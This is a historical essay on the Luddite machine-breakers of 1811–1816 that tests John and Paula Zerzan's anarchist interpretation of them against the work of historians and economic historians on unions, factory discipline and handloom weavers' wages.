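# John Zerzan on the Luddites and the Case for Refusing Machines

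## The Luddites and Zerzan's essays about them

John Zerzan, an American anarchist writer, argues that the English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816 understood what the factory would do to their lives and were right to fight it. He first made the case in two 1970s essays written with Paula Zerzan, and he returned to it alone in 2013.

These workers, the Luddites, raided workshops and mills in organised bands and signed their threats with the name of a leader, Ned Ludd, who probably never existed. Machine-breaking, the destruction of an employer's equipment as protest or as pressure, goes back at least to 1675, when weavers in the Spitalfields district of London destroyed engines that could each do the work of several people. Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' letters and proclamations, lists several more cases from the century that followed. Machine-breakers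 did not always object to the machines themselves. Griffin's review of the scholarship, *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, gives the example of striking miners near Newcastle who smashed colliery pumping engines in 1789. Nobody had lost a job to the pumps, and deep mining depended on them, so breaking them stopped all work.

### The putting-out system

Before factories, much of English textile production ran on the putting-out system. Merchants supplied workers with materials, paid them by the piece to make goods at home or in small workshops, and sold the finished goods. Zerzan and Zerzan (1977), in *Industrialism & Domestication*, stress the workers' freedom under this system: they had no overseer, could take work from several masters, and controlled their own time.

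The historian Adrian Randall gives a harsher account of the stocking trade in *Engines of Mischief* (2006). He explains that few knitters owned the frame they worked on. They rented it and owed the rent every week, whether or not they had produced anything. But the merchant, called a hosier, was vulnerable too. He could not set the pace of work, and his capital was in other people's houses, scattered over dozens of villages, where a few men with hammers could destroy it. Knitters had used that weakness in disputes long before 1811.

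Around 1811, work in Britain became scarce and bread became expensive. Britain's trade war with Napoleon had led the United States to close its ports to British ships, which hurt the Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire wool industries in particular, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were both poor.

### The Midlands: wide frames and cut-ups

The stocking frame was over two hundred years old by then, and the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire, who made their living on it, did not object to the machine itself. They objected to how some hosiers used one version of it, the wide frame. A proper stocking came off the frame knitted to shape. The wide frame produced a broad flat piece of cloth, and hosiers had begun to sell stockings cut from this cloth and sewn up at the back. These "cut-ups" were cheap, and women and apprentices could make them with hardly any training.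 Randall points out that wide frames had long produced pantaloons without dispute. The trouble started when hosiers used them for stockings, at a time when piece rates were already falling.

The knitters also believed the law supported them. They read a charter from Charles II to the Framework Knitters' Company as allowing only fully shaped hose, and the charter permitted the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles".

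The first raids did no lasting damage. In February 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold, near Nottingham, disabled the frames they objected to by pulling out the jack-wires. According to Griffin, they left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers did not give way. On 11 March knitters from the surrounding villages demonstrated in Nottingham, and that night a crowd at Arnold smashed the frames. Randall puts the number smashed at fifty, Griffin at sixty, and Knitting Together, a website on the history of the trade, at sixty-three. Knitting Together counts another two hundred across the county in the next three weeks, and more than eight hundred in all by 1812.

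A promise of the old prices kept the summer quiet, but it broke down in the autumn. On the night of 10 November, raiders attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. Gunfire killed one of them and drove the rest off. They regrouped, forced their way in and smashed the furniture and every wide frame, but left the standard frames alone. This was selective refusal, the rejection of a particular machine or a particular use of it. Total refusal would mean rejecting industrial technology as a whole, and much of the argument over Zerzan is about which of the two the Luddites intended. Their targets widened a little that month to include standard frames working at cut prices and some frames that women operated. Between raids the knitters kept negotiating, and some hosiers raised their rates. The agreements never held across the trade, and by early 1812 a local paper reported nearly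 a hundred frames broken in a week.

### Yorkshire: gig mills and shearing frames

In the West Riding of Yorkshire, the machines themselves threatened the croppers' trade. Croppers finished woollen cloth by cutting the raised nap, its fuzzy surface, smooth with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. A gig mill raised the nap mechanically and a shearing frame cut it, so together the two machines replaced the cropper's work. The law had prohibited gig mills since the reign of Edward VI. Parliament repealed the regulations in 1809 after years of lobbying by the larger manufacturers, and the croppers lost their last legal defence.

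The raids began around Huddersfield in February 1812. Men with blackened faces broke into small finishing shops at night, worked quickly and answered a roll-call by number. One victim testified that they wished him goodnight. By early April most of the small masters had lost their shearing frames or taken them down, so the big mills were the main targets left. About three hundred men wrecked one at Horbury on 9 April, doing some £700 of damage. Two nights later between 130 and 150 men marched on Rawfolds mill, where the owner, William Cartwright, was waiting with soldiers behind reinforced doors. According to History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*, the defenders fired about 140 rounds in twenty minutes. The attackers never got inside, and two of them died of their wounds.

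After that defeat some of the croppers turned to murder. They tried and failed to kill Cartwright. At the end of April four men shot another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home from market, and he died of his wounds. The Luddites then began raiding for guns instead of attacking machinery.

### Lancashire and Cheshire: power looms

Cotton weavers faced the steam-powered loom, which became profitable for coarse cloth only around 1811. Larger manufacturers put these looms in factories, where a small party with hammers could do little, so crowds attacked them. The attacks often took place in daylight and overlapped with food riots and radical politics. On 14 April 1812, more than three thousand people forced their way into a mill at Edgley, near Stockport, and destroyed the looms. On 20 April, guards at Burton's mill in Middleton fired on another crowd and fatally wounded five people.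 The crowd came back the next day and burned the owner's house. On 24 April, rioters set fire to a mill at Westhoughton that held some 170 steam looms, causing a loss of over £6,000.

Many of these people did not work in the trades that the machines threatened. Randall notes that the dead from the fighting with troops at Middleton included miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier, and that neither of the men who died after Rawfolds was a cropper. In all three regions, whole communities protected the Luddites. Burton's firm stopped using its power looms, but the weavers won no general concession.

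### The law, the army and the gallows

An Act of 1788 already punished frame-breaking with up to fourteen years' transportation, meaning exile to a penal colony. In February 1812 the government asked for the death penalty, and Parliament agreed the following month, over the protests of Lord Byron and a few others in the Lords. The town clerk of Nottingham, who opposed the Luddites, had reported that his informers would stop talking once their evidence could get a man hanged. Randall judges the new Act as useless for prosecution as the earlier one, though he thinks the threat of hanging changed the mood in the Midlands.

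The Act covered only machinery in the framework-knitting trade, and the Nottingham raiders tried that March had committed their offences before it passed. The court therefore sentenced them under the old law, transporting five men by Randall's count and seven by History Today's. In May, a special court in Lancashire passed eight death sentences for crimes including food rioting and arson, but heard no charge of machine-breaking. The worst punishments came at York in January 1813, where the authorities hanged three men for Horsfall's murder and hanged fourteen others eight days later. The York court also tried burglaries that had little connection to Luddism, though all seventeen deaths are often attributed to it.

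Troops did more than the courts to suppress the Luddites. By Randall's figures, General Maitland had about 7,000 soldiers in and around Manchester, with another 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. Local militia brought the total to perhaps 35,000. By early May 1812 this was a bigger army than Wellington had taken to fight the French in Spain and Portugal. Large-scale machine-breaking had mostly stopped by then, although it broke out again in the Midlands in 1814 and 1816. Binfield gives the soldiers and spies only part of the credit, and also points to the end of the trade restrictions, lower food prices and some concessions on wages and the use of machines.

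### Ned Ludd and the word "Luddite"

In the usual story, Ludd was an apprentice knitter in Leicestershire who lost his temper in about 1779 and smashed a stocking frame with a hammer. The story appeared in the Nottingham Review in December 1811, when the raids were already well under way, and no one has found independent evidence for it. Smith, in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, thinks Ludd was probably a real person. Griffin traces the name to a Leicestershire expression for a machine-breaker, which would explain how it could spread whether or not Ludd existed.

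In Randall's version, Ned's master scolded him for knitting too loosely and told him to "square his needles", meaning to adjust the mechanism. Ned flattened the needles. In their first essay, the Zerzans say Ned smashed the frames because he would not do shoddy work. This nearly reverses Randall's version, in which the shoddy work was Ned's own.

"Luddite" later became an insult. Randall calls the picture of the Luddite as a blind enemy of progress a product of Victorian pride in industry. That picture survived into the 1980s, when opponents of the miners' leader Arthur Scargill called him a "pithead Luddite" during the British coal strike. Binfield rejects any use of the word outside its historical setting, which would also rule out friendly uses such as "neo-Luddism", the name for modern opposition to new technology that claims the Luddites as forerunners.

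### Zerzan and the essays

Zerzan came to the Luddites from the labour movement, where he had been a union officer and then a critic of unions. He only later became the best-known advocate of anarcho-primitivism, the view that civilisation itself, including farming, is the source of domination and should be given up.

John and Paula Zerzan published *Who Killed Ned Ludd?* in the April 1976 issue of Fifth Estate, a radical Detroit paper. The essay presents Luddism as a revolutionary movement that trade unions helped to defeat. It uses the vocabulary of the anti-authoritarian left, with much about class struggle and the producer's "control of the productive processes" but nothing about leaving civilisation behind. Some of its facts are loose. It claims that the troops deployed against the Luddites in 1812 outnumbered all the forces Wellington commanded against Napoleon, whereas historians compare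 them with the army he took to the Peninsula.

Zerzan and Zerzan followed it in October 1977 with "Industrialism and Domestication", which places the Luddites near the end of a century of riots, pilfered materials and wrecked spinning machines. Domestication here means taming people to fit a system of work and authority, much as farmers tame animals. The essay argues that employers built factories largely to achieve this.

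Readers today usually know Zerzan's later work and can easily read its doctrine back into these two essays. In *From A to Zerzan*, a profile in Eugene Weekly, from his home town in Oregon, he says he came upon the anthropology of hunter-gatherers by accident in the 1980s and found it a revelation. The ideas were circulating at Fifth Estate somewhat earlier. Watson (2010), in *Introduction to the Origins of Primitivism Set*, dates the paper's first primitivist essay to 1977, and his collection includes a 1978 dispute between the Zerzans and the paper's staff.

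The reprints obscure the order further. In *Elements of Refusal*, a collection under his name alone, Zerzan (1988) placed both joint essays straight after newer pieces against time, language, number, art and agriculture. In one of those pieces, he dismisses the view that technology is neutral, meaning that a machine is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its ownership and use matter. This placement makes the Luddites look like early opponents of technology in general, a claim that does not appear in the 1976 essay.

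Zerzan (2013), in *Industrialism and its discontents*, does come close to making it. He wrote the essay alone, again for Fifth Estate, and reprinted it in *Why Hope?* (2015). It opens with Frankenstein and artificial intelligence and goes back as far as the clearing of forests in the Stone Age. Zerzan blames the industrial breakthrough of 1800–1820 for global warming. He also retells the Bulwell raid, misdating it to March 1811, and takes the raiders' choice of wide frames as a sign of hostility to standardised, mass-produced life. The knitters themselves complained about prices, untrained labour and the reputation of their stockings. Zerzan seems aware of the limits of his evidence, because he writes that machine-breakers fought the ravages of industrialism and only "to some often hard-to-pinpoint degree" industrialism itself.

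## What "Who Killed Ned Ludd?" argues, and how it stands up

In "Who Killed Ned Ludd?", published in Fifth Estate, the Zerzans argue that the Luddites came close to stopping industrial capitalism, and that trade unions did more than soldiers or hangings to defeat them. Their case rests on five claims that they don't separate, though the evidence for each is very different.

### 1. The revolt was against shoddy work, not new machines

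The Zerzans say there is no evidence that employers were introducing new machinery when Luddism began. The workers were attacking "the new slip-shod methods" that employers had imposed on existing machines, especially the cut-ups. They also deny that the motive was economic.

The Luddites in the Midlands were not attacking new kinds of machine. The Nottingham Review explained in December 1811 that knitters were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because they produced worthless goods. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, agrees that the Midlands raids of 1811–12 were not aimed at new machinery. Some people at the time thought otherwise. The Duke of Newcastle told the Home Office that a newly invented machine was letting hosiers employ women in place of men, and an early account reproduced in History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*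 says the rioters destroyed "newly-erected stocking-frames". But a newly erected frame can be of an old design, and hosiers had used wide frames for years.

The denial of an economic motive is harder to accept, because the knitters kept mentioning quality and price together. In a letter that Randall reprints, "Genaral Lud" warned the hosier George Rowbottom not to give out work unless it was "full fashion full price and proper size". The song "General Ludd's Triumph" looks forward to "full fashioned work at the old fashion'd price". A poster of November 1811 accused another hosier, Charles Lacy, of making fraudulent cotton net, clearing £15,000 from it and reducing seven hundred workers to poverty. Bad work and low pay were one grievance, since cut-ups let a hosier hire people who would accept lower pay.

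The claim fails in Yorkshire and Lancashire, where croppers and weavers attacked machines that threatened to replace them. At Honley, near Huddersfield, James Brook had recently bought a shearing frame and dismantled it for fear of the Luddites. They came anyway, smashed the frame and left his other shears alone. Midlands workers also attacked new machines a few years later. *The Pentrich Rising* describes a raid on John Heathcot's lace factory at Loughborough in June 1816, where sixteen men destroyed more than fifty frames of a new type after the firm cut wages by a third.

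Zerzan later dropped the claim without comment. In his 2013 essay, he describes the raids of 1811–1816 as the destruction of "newly introduced textile machinery".

### 2. The Luddites were organised and had wide support

The evidence for this is good. At Beeston and Blidworth, in Nottinghamshire, raiders posted men on the roads out and threatened to shoot anyone who went for help. Nottingham's corporation and hosiers put up £2,000 for information about the frame-breakers. "Ned Lud's Office" responded by offering £2,000 for information about people spreading false rumours about them. The official reward failed, and the town clerk complained that he could hardly find anyone in the trade "who is not heart and soul embarked in it".

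The Zerzans go further and say the Luddites organised "even federally", across all trades. Navickas (2005), in *The search for 'General Ludd'*, doubts that Luddism had clear aims or organisation. There was some contact between regions, but she thinks Luddites and magistrates both believed in a much larger network than really existed. Thomas Whittaker, a Stockport silk weaver who may have been a spy, said in July 1812 that seven counties were expected to have 500,000 men capable of bearing arms. Navickas thinks this belief mattered more than the network itself. People worn down by two decades of war, with no radical leader nearby, invented General Ludd and gave him regiments modelled on the militia they knew. The myth helped to unite the movement across regions that no chain of command could hold together.

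As evidence of popular support, the Zerzans quote Hobsbawm on the "overwhelming sympathy for machine-wreckers in all parts of the population", and apply it to the years around 1812. Hobsbawm was writing about machine-breaking in general, up to 1830, and his point was that many employers disliked the machines too. Merchants and woollen manufacturers in Rossendale, Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms some years before the workers smashed them. In 1830 some farmers left their threshing machines out for the crowd to destroy. Small masters feared that bigger rivals would ruin them. Their sympathy was real, but they wanted to stay in business, so it is poor evidence of a revolt against capitalism.

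### 3. Their aims were revolutionary

The Zerzans base this on a leaflet from Leeds ("all Nobles and tyrants must be brought down"), reports of armed preparations in Yorkshire and Lancashire, and the historian E. P. Thompson's view that a general insurrection could still have succeeded as late as 1819.

The leaflet is genuine. Binfield (2004) quotes more of it in *Luddites and Luddism*, including a call for croppers, weavers and the public to take up arms, overthrow George III and his son, and set up a new government. But Binfield uses it to show how Yorkshire differed from the Midlands, where the knitters were the least inclined to insurrection of the Luddite trades. The knitters had a royal charter to appeal to, whereas the croppers had lost their last legal protection in 1809. Nottingham letter-writers did threaten the Prince Regent by June 1812, but only after months of failed bargaining.

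This regional difference weakens the essay more than any of its factual slips. The Zerzans take the Luddites' motive from Nottingham, where knitters wanted properly made stockings, and their politics from Yorkshire, where croppers wanted to get rid of a machine. They present the two as one movement with one purpose.

Historians have argued for decades about how revolutionary even the northern Luddites were. Even Thompson stopped short of calling Luddism revolutionary, describing it as "a quasi-insurrectionary movement which continually trembled on the edge of ulterior revolutionary objectives". Malcolm Thomis argued in 1970 that the Luddites broke machines as a calculated policy and had no substantive link with revolutionary politics. Thompson valued the oral tradition that Frank Peel recorded in the late nineteenth century, while Thomis thought it unreliable. The Zerzans list Peel's book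 in their bibliography. John Dinwiddy took a middle position in 1979, arguing that industrial conflict and radical politics became entangled in the later stages of northern Luddism, but he found no sign of this in the Midlands.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from spies. One of them, known as "B", reported that Napoleon was ready to send men and arms and that tens of thousands more men were standing by in Ireland. Another, John Stones, apparently told workers near Bolton that radicals in London were only waiting for the north to rise. If so, he was encouraging the plot he was supposed to be watching. The authorities also treated secret oaths as a sign of treason, but Randall points out that the cloth dressers' union had used a similar oath in 1802.

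Anonymous letters can mislead just as badly. In May 1812 a Gloucestershire clothier received a letter signed "E. LUD" that claimed credit for burning two mills and promised "more bread or Blod". The writer was Thomas Gardner, a fifteen-year-old employee, and the fires seem to have been accidental.

There probably were revolutionaries among the northern Luddites in 1812, but the evidence does not show that the movement as a whole wanted revolution. People planning treason do not usually keep written records, and the raids for guns in Yorkshire need some explanation. In Halifax, a veteran radical named John Baines swore in a government spy on a Bible. But Baines was a hatter, not a cropper. Randall thinks Luddism became both more political and easier for spies to penetrate as it spread beyond the croppers, who could test a stranger by asking him to finish a piece of cloth.

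### 4. Unions were an available alternative, and they killed Luddism

Historians had often treated machine-breaking as the last resort of workers who had no unions. The Zerzans reply that textile workers had a long tradition of unions, and that the Combination Acts, which banned unions between 1799 and 1824, went largely unenforced. On this view, workers could have relied on unions but chose to break frames instead.

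According to the Zerzans, the authorities saw how useful unions could be. Midlands MPs urged Gravenor Henson, the knitters' leader, to oppose Luddism. The knitters' committee "issued specific instructions to workmen not to damage frames". Courts gave union members light sentences or none, while Luddites "were usually hanged". Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824–25 with the support of many employers, and the historian Frank Darvall thought this calmed popular discontent. The Zerzans conclude that legal unions bargained only over wages and hours and left management in control of the work.

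The statement about hanging is wrong for the Midlands in 1812. The Nottingham trials that March ended in transportation or acquittal. James Towle and six others were later hanged over the Loughborough raid.

The order of events is a bigger problem. Most of the raiding had stopped by May 1812. By Randall's account, the knitters formally set up their United Committee to lobby Parliament only after direct action had failed, and the House of Lords rejected their bill that July. A union with so little to offer seems unlikely to have lured workers away from frame-breaking. Parliament repealed the Combination Acts eight years after Loughborough, too late to explain the decline in raiding in 1812.

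Hobsbawm's work raises a deeper objection, because he denies that machine-breaking and trade unionism were rivals. He called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" and regarded it as an ordinary trade union method at that stage of industry. Scattered, badly paid workers with no strike fund could not easily keep a strike going, since somebody would always take the work. Breaking a machine stopped production even if some workers were disloyal. The threat also discouraged employers from cutting wages, because they stood to lose their capital as well as a few weeks' profit.

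He supports this with an 1814 letter from the town clerk of Nottingham. The knitters were on strike against J. and George Ray, and the clerk thought an ordinary strike would work there because most of the firm's workers owned their own frames. Most other firms owned the frames and rented them out, and he expected that the best way to coerce those firms would be the "former manner of carrying on war by destroying their frames". The clerk assumed that the same organisation could use either method.

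Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, also saw an overlap, and traced Luddism to the secret world of illegal unions. He called the last part of his chapter on the Luddites "By Order of the Trade". In "General Ludd's Triumph", the frames are similarly condemned "By unanimous vote of the Trade", and Ludd carries out the sentence. In April 1812 the knitters' petition to Parliament collected over 10,000 signatures within days, from the same communities that had been hiding frame-breakers all winter. Randall does not find it credible to divide these people into Luddites and trade unionists. He also gives little weight to Henson's public criticism of machine-breaking. Many officials suspected that Henson was Ned Ludd, so he could hardly have said anything else.

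The Zerzans do have some support from Thomis, who separated the Nottinghamshire frame-breakers from the trade unionists. More recently Matthew Roberts, whose work Griffin summarises, has found that trade unionism was central in Nottingham itself but not in the surrounding villages, where more of the frame-breaking took place. A committee in town that ordered workers not to damage frames may have had little hold over those damaging them. But the Zerzans' case needs both Thompson's view that the Luddites were revolutionary and Thomis's view that they were separate from the unions, and each historian rejected the other's view.

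By 2013 Zerzan had softened the charge. He still held that unions discipline workers, citing the 1976 essay, but he now called unionism "much less some kind of conspiracy than an accommodation" to the pressures of industrial wage labour. This later position is easier to defend. Hobsbawm describes how unions gradually stopped trying to keep unwanted machines out and instead sought union pay and conditions for the people who worked them. He dates the change from the 1840s in some trades and the 1890s in most, long after the Luddites had gone.

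### 5. A fight over the quality of work puts all of capitalism in question

The Zerzans argue that a worker cannot defend the integrity of his work without challenging capitalism as a whole. They know that an end to "fraudulent work" sounds like a modest demand, but they argue that it "necessarily becomes a cataclysm" if he pursues it far enough.

The raid on Edward Hollingworth's workshop at Bulwell, where the frame-breakers spared the standard frames, is a good test of Zerzan's argument. He claims that their choice of targets shows "a combative hostility to standardization and standardized, mass-produced life". Luddite Bicentenary's *10th November 1811* (2011) recounts that Hollingworth knew the raiders were coming and had moved some frames to Nottingham, barricaded the house and brought in armed friends. Between sixty and seventy men marched on the house with 21 firearms.

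A letter signed "Ned Lu[d]", probably meant for Hollingworth, suggests a narrower aim. The text is damaged, but the writer seems to have given him a choice of taking down the frames, no longer paying workers in goods, or making the stockings properly. An employer could have met those terms and stayed in business. When some hosiers raised their rates later that month, the knitters published an address thanking them and listing the firms that had signed the agreement. Randall takes this to imply that these firms' property was now safe.

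The knitters wanted their trade to have standards, with a fixed list of prices, one approved way of making a stocking, and proper apprenticeships. In 1808 their company sued a man who had set up shop without being a member of the trade, and won. If the raid was part of a trade dispute, that would explain why the standard frames survived. Zerzan's reading does not easily explain it, since those frames were machines too, and Hollingworth was using them to make goods for sale.

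Accounts of the Luddites can make them seem too tame. In Smithsonian Magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, Binfield says they were "totally fine with machines" and cared only about good products, trained workers and decent pay. That does not fit the croppers, or the Yorkshire leaflet in his own collection. Even in the Midlands, he reads one declaration as claiming that the knitters' charter could override an Act of Parliament. Although Hobsbawm stressed bargaining, he thought machine-breakers were defending their freedom and dignity as well as their wages.

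The Zerzans could also be right about the consequences of the demand, whatever the knitters intended. If the trade decided what could be sold and who could make it, no hosier could undercut his rivals with cheap stockings. When the Lords rejected the knitters' bill, Lord Sidmouth hoped that nobody would try to bring such a principle before the House again.

But English capitalism had operated under rules like these before. After the weavers' riots of 1726–27 in the west of England, Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave the men most of what they wanted. In Spitalfields, many master silk-weavers wanted to keep the Acts that regulated their trade, because the district stayed peaceful under them. The knitters threatened one way of making money from stockings, and the Zerzans give no good reason why that conflict had to grow into a fight against capitalism itself.

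### How the Zerzans use historians

Many of the historians cited in the 1976 essay did not share its conclusions, as the Zerzans sometimes admit. They complain that Peter Stearns is condescending about the Luddites, for example, but still find "a grain of truth" in what he writes. It is reasonable to cite such historians for facts, and a report that troops could not catch the Luddites is more convincing when it comes from a historian who thinks the Luddites were misguided. But quoting that historian cannot prove that the Luddites were revolutionaries if the historian looked at the same facts and decided they were not.

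The essay was also hard for its first readers to check, because it had no footnotes and its short bibliography left out Hobsbawm and several other writers it quotes. To check the inflated comparison with Wellington's forces, readers would have needed Hobsbawm's article, which compares the 12,000 troops sent against the Luddites only with Wellington's 1808 expedition.

Zerzan's 2013 essay has 78 notes, but he still draws conclusions that his sources do not support. He cites Navickas for the idea that Luddism was a widely shared "narrative or vision", then adds that an understanding of "the corrosive nature of technological progress" was at its heart. Navickas instead found exhaustion with the war, hatred of the magistrates and mockery of their authority in the myth of General Ludd. She describes Luddism as "a desperate adjunct" of early trade unionism, the movement that the Zerzans had accused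 of killing it.

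## Whether resisting the factory was rational

Breaking a machine could make sense for three reasons. It could be a way of bargaining, as Hobsbawm held. It could protect a worker's income, if the machine was going to lower his wages. Or it could protect a way of life that he valued for more than the money it brought in. Zerzan's argument depends on the third reason, because only someone defending a way of life has cause to refuse the factory at any wage. A man who breaks a frame to get a better rate can stop once he gets it, and an employer could in principle buy off a man who fears only for his income.

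### The argument of "Industrialism and Domestication"

In their 1977 essay, Zerzan and Zerzan begin with the home workers' control of their own time. Many preferred leisure to extra pay. The economic historian T. S. Ashton wrote of "the almost universal practice of working a short week". Home workers also kept some of the merchant's raw materials, and magistrates were reluctant to convict them for it.

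Employers wanted to end this. William Temple, who had dealt with the weavers of Gloucestershire, wrote in 1739 that labourers would be sober and industrious only if they had to work every hour they physically could to live. The historian Sidney Pollard wrote that the masters' dependence on "unsupervised and unsupervisable" workshops drove them to look for new ways of production. David Landes, in *The Unbound Prometheus*, wrote that employers began to think about "watchful overseers" and machines that would curb "the insolence and dishonesty of the men".

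The Zerzans conclude that employers built factories largely to impose discipline. Their main example is Richard Arkwright, who developed the water frame, a cotton-spinning machine, and put it in mills. Arkwright said his workers had to attend more regularly and so "became more orderly in their conduct". Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system, described how it took each delicate process away from the craftsman and gave it to "self-acting machinery". He thought Arkwright's hardest task had been to train people "to renounce their desultory habits of work".

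According to the Zerzans, workers correctly saw the factory as a threat to tame them, and they resisted it even when this cost them money. One hosier told a parliamentary committee that he had broken up his workshop because the men hated regular hours and "could not go in and out as they pleased". Spinners were still missing from the mills on Mondays and Tuesdays in 1800, and hundreds of thousands of handloom weavers stayed for decades in a trade that no longer paid. By about 1830, in the Zerzans' account, the factory had tamed the workers. Zerzan's essay "Axis Point of American Industrialism" extends the argument to the United States.

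### Why employers built factories

Much of this evidence could equally reflect the expense of idle machinery. An employer who has paid for a water wheel and a thousand spindles loses money whenever the spinners take Monday off, so he will want regular hours whatever his reason for building the mill. Arkwright was describing an effect of mill work and Ure an obstacle to it, so neither remark shows that mills were built to impose discipline.

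The economist Stephen Marglin had made a more careful case in "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974), which the Zerzans do not mention. Berg (1988) sets out his argument in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*. Under the putting-out system, merchants divided the work into small tasks and kept the buying and selling to themselves, so workers came to depend on them. Tinel (2013) calls this a "divide and conquer" hypothesis in *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour?*. Merchants then gathered the workers into factories and took control of how long and how hard they worked.

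Marglin's claim depends on the difference between profit and efficiency. A method is more efficient if it makes more cloth from the same labour and materials. A factory that makes more cloth by keeping people at work longer can be more profitable without being more efficient. Marglin pointed out that some early factories used the same jennies and handlooms that people had in their cottages, so better equipment could not explain why those factories were profitable.

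Landes (1986), in *What Do Bosses Really Do?*, replied that Marglin had misread history. He asked why, if employers added nothing, workers didn't hire the machines and expertise themselves and keep the profit. According to Berg, Landes accepted that employers wanted control, since Marglin had taken much of that argument from Landes's own earlier book. But Landes argued that putting-out was so cheap that only powered machinery could beat it. The Zerzans had quoted him only on employers' wish for control, but he wrote that the factory succeeded because of "not the wish, but the muscle".

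Berg thinks that Marglin neglected machines and that Landes wrote as if technology could have taken only one path. The water frame is her best example. Arkwright's 1769 version was small and turned by a handle, so people could have used it at home. A historian she quotes suspects Arkwright feared that cottagers would copy the machine and make his patent worthless. He and his partners licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. On this account, the wish for control did help to create the cotton mill, but Arkwright wanted to control his invention more than he wanted to control how people worked.

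The power loom is a better test because the economic historian Robert Allen calculated its running costs in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016). William Horrocks's loom of 1803 was the first to succeed commercially. Allowing for stoppages, it averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. The slower machine could compete because mills ran it for twelve to fourteen hours a day and paid the women who minded it less than hand weavers earned. Allen links both advantages to Marglin. But the loom also needed a new machine that dressed the yarn with flour paste before weaving, which allowed one person to mind two looms. Allen calculates that without this machine, even a slightly faster loom would have returned minus 32 per cent on the investment, so longer hours alone could not have made it profitable.

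Allen also describes the linen trade in Ulster, where employers could have used power looms in the 1840s with only small changes. They kept their hand weavers, who cost about a shilling a day, and switched in the 1850s after famine and emigration had raised wages. If these employers had mainly wanted to discipline their weavers, cheap labour would have been no reason to wait.

### How free the home workers were

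Mark Harrison, in *Crowds and History* (1988), challenged the idea that irregular hours were normal before the factory. In a footnote to his 2013 essay, Zerzan concedes that such work accuses Ashton, Landes and others of overgeneralising, but replies only that "the overall description seems valid". The dispute matters to his case because workers who already kept regular hours had less to lose from the factory.

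Cotton weavers probably did have free time to lose. Allen assumes that they took both Sunday and "Saint Monday" off and worked about 47 hours over the other five days, not counting meals. But their free time depended on the price of weaving. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024) repeats an estimate that weavers in the best years earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. By the 1830s people generally believed that weavers were working fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week, for far less. They still had no overseer, but they could not afford to take time off.

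Freedom also varied by trade and region. In mid-eighteenth-century Lancashire, cotton workers could deal with competing merchants. In the East Midlands, Berg says, too many people were looking for work, and putting-out in framework knitting was "highly exploitative". The knitters there began the Luddite raids, and they had little of the independence the Zerzans describe.

### What happened to the weavers' earnings

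In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week, twice the pay of a cotton-factory worker. By 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence and the factory worker 124, and by 1830 the weaver earned 75. Acemoglu and Johnson also cite a parliamentary committee's finding that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of provisions around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by 1818–1825.

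Weavers therefore had good reason to fear for their incomes, but power looms probably did not cause the first part of the fall. Average pay across the cotton industry dropped from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815. Factory wages hardly moved, so the loss fell on the weavers. Britain had only a few thousand power looms at the time, and even in 1820 it had about 14,000, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and some 56,000 more people had taken it up since 1806, which must have helped to push rates down. Allen dates the collapse to after 1815. On either dating, the power looms that crowds attacked in 1812 were hurting weavers less than they would later, when they ruined the trade. This supports the Zerzans' claim that the machine-breakers were clear-sighted, although poverty was a large part of what they had to fear.

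### Independence or no alternative

The weavers who stayed at the handloom are the Zerzans' best evidence that workers put independence above money. Landes, Thompson and Hobsbawm all thought independence mattered to the weavers. Thompson wrote that they resisted the power-loom sheds "until poverty broke down all defences". He also described the life they stood to lose, in which a family worked together, ate when it chose, and could talk and sing while working.

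Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this was part of the explanation but stress how few other jobs there were. Weaving factories employed about 11,000 people in 1820, so most of the 240,000 handloom weavers could not have found work in them even if they had wanted to. Factory owners also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Spinning was already mechanised, enclosure had made it harder to go back to the land, and no other industry was booming.

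The dates are also a problem for the Zerzans. Handloom weavers earned more than factory workers until 1815, so during the main Luddite years a weaver who avoided the factory was also choosing the better-paid job. Staying at the loom meant earning less only later. In the 1820s factories expanded and the pay gap widened, yet at least 200,000 handloom weavers remained in the early 1830s. Some of them must have been refusing factory work, but we can't tell from the totals how many.

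The hosier who had to close his workshop is better evidence than the weavers, because his men turned down regular hours and could evidently afford to. But other workers welcomed the mills. A 1779 letter from Cromford in Derbyshire, where Arkwright had a mill, said that five or six thousand miners and other men could assemble within an hour to defend it. Rioters had wrecked his mill at Birkacre in Lancashire that year. The men's wives and children earned a living at the Cromford mill. The writer was plainly on Arkwright's side and may have exaggerated the number, but the motive is believable.

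### What later generations gained

Allen coined the phrase "Engels' pause" for the decades when British output grew faster than wages. In *Engels' pause* (2009), he calculates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

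Other economic historians dispute the first pair of figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects the 46 per cent to 39 and notes that Allen's own price index would raise the 12 per cent to 18. Two rival studies put real wage growth at 35 and 46.5 per cent, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data. He also disputes Allen's finding that labour's share of national income shrank. He estimates that it barely changed and that profits grew at the expense of landlords' rents. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, still describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840.

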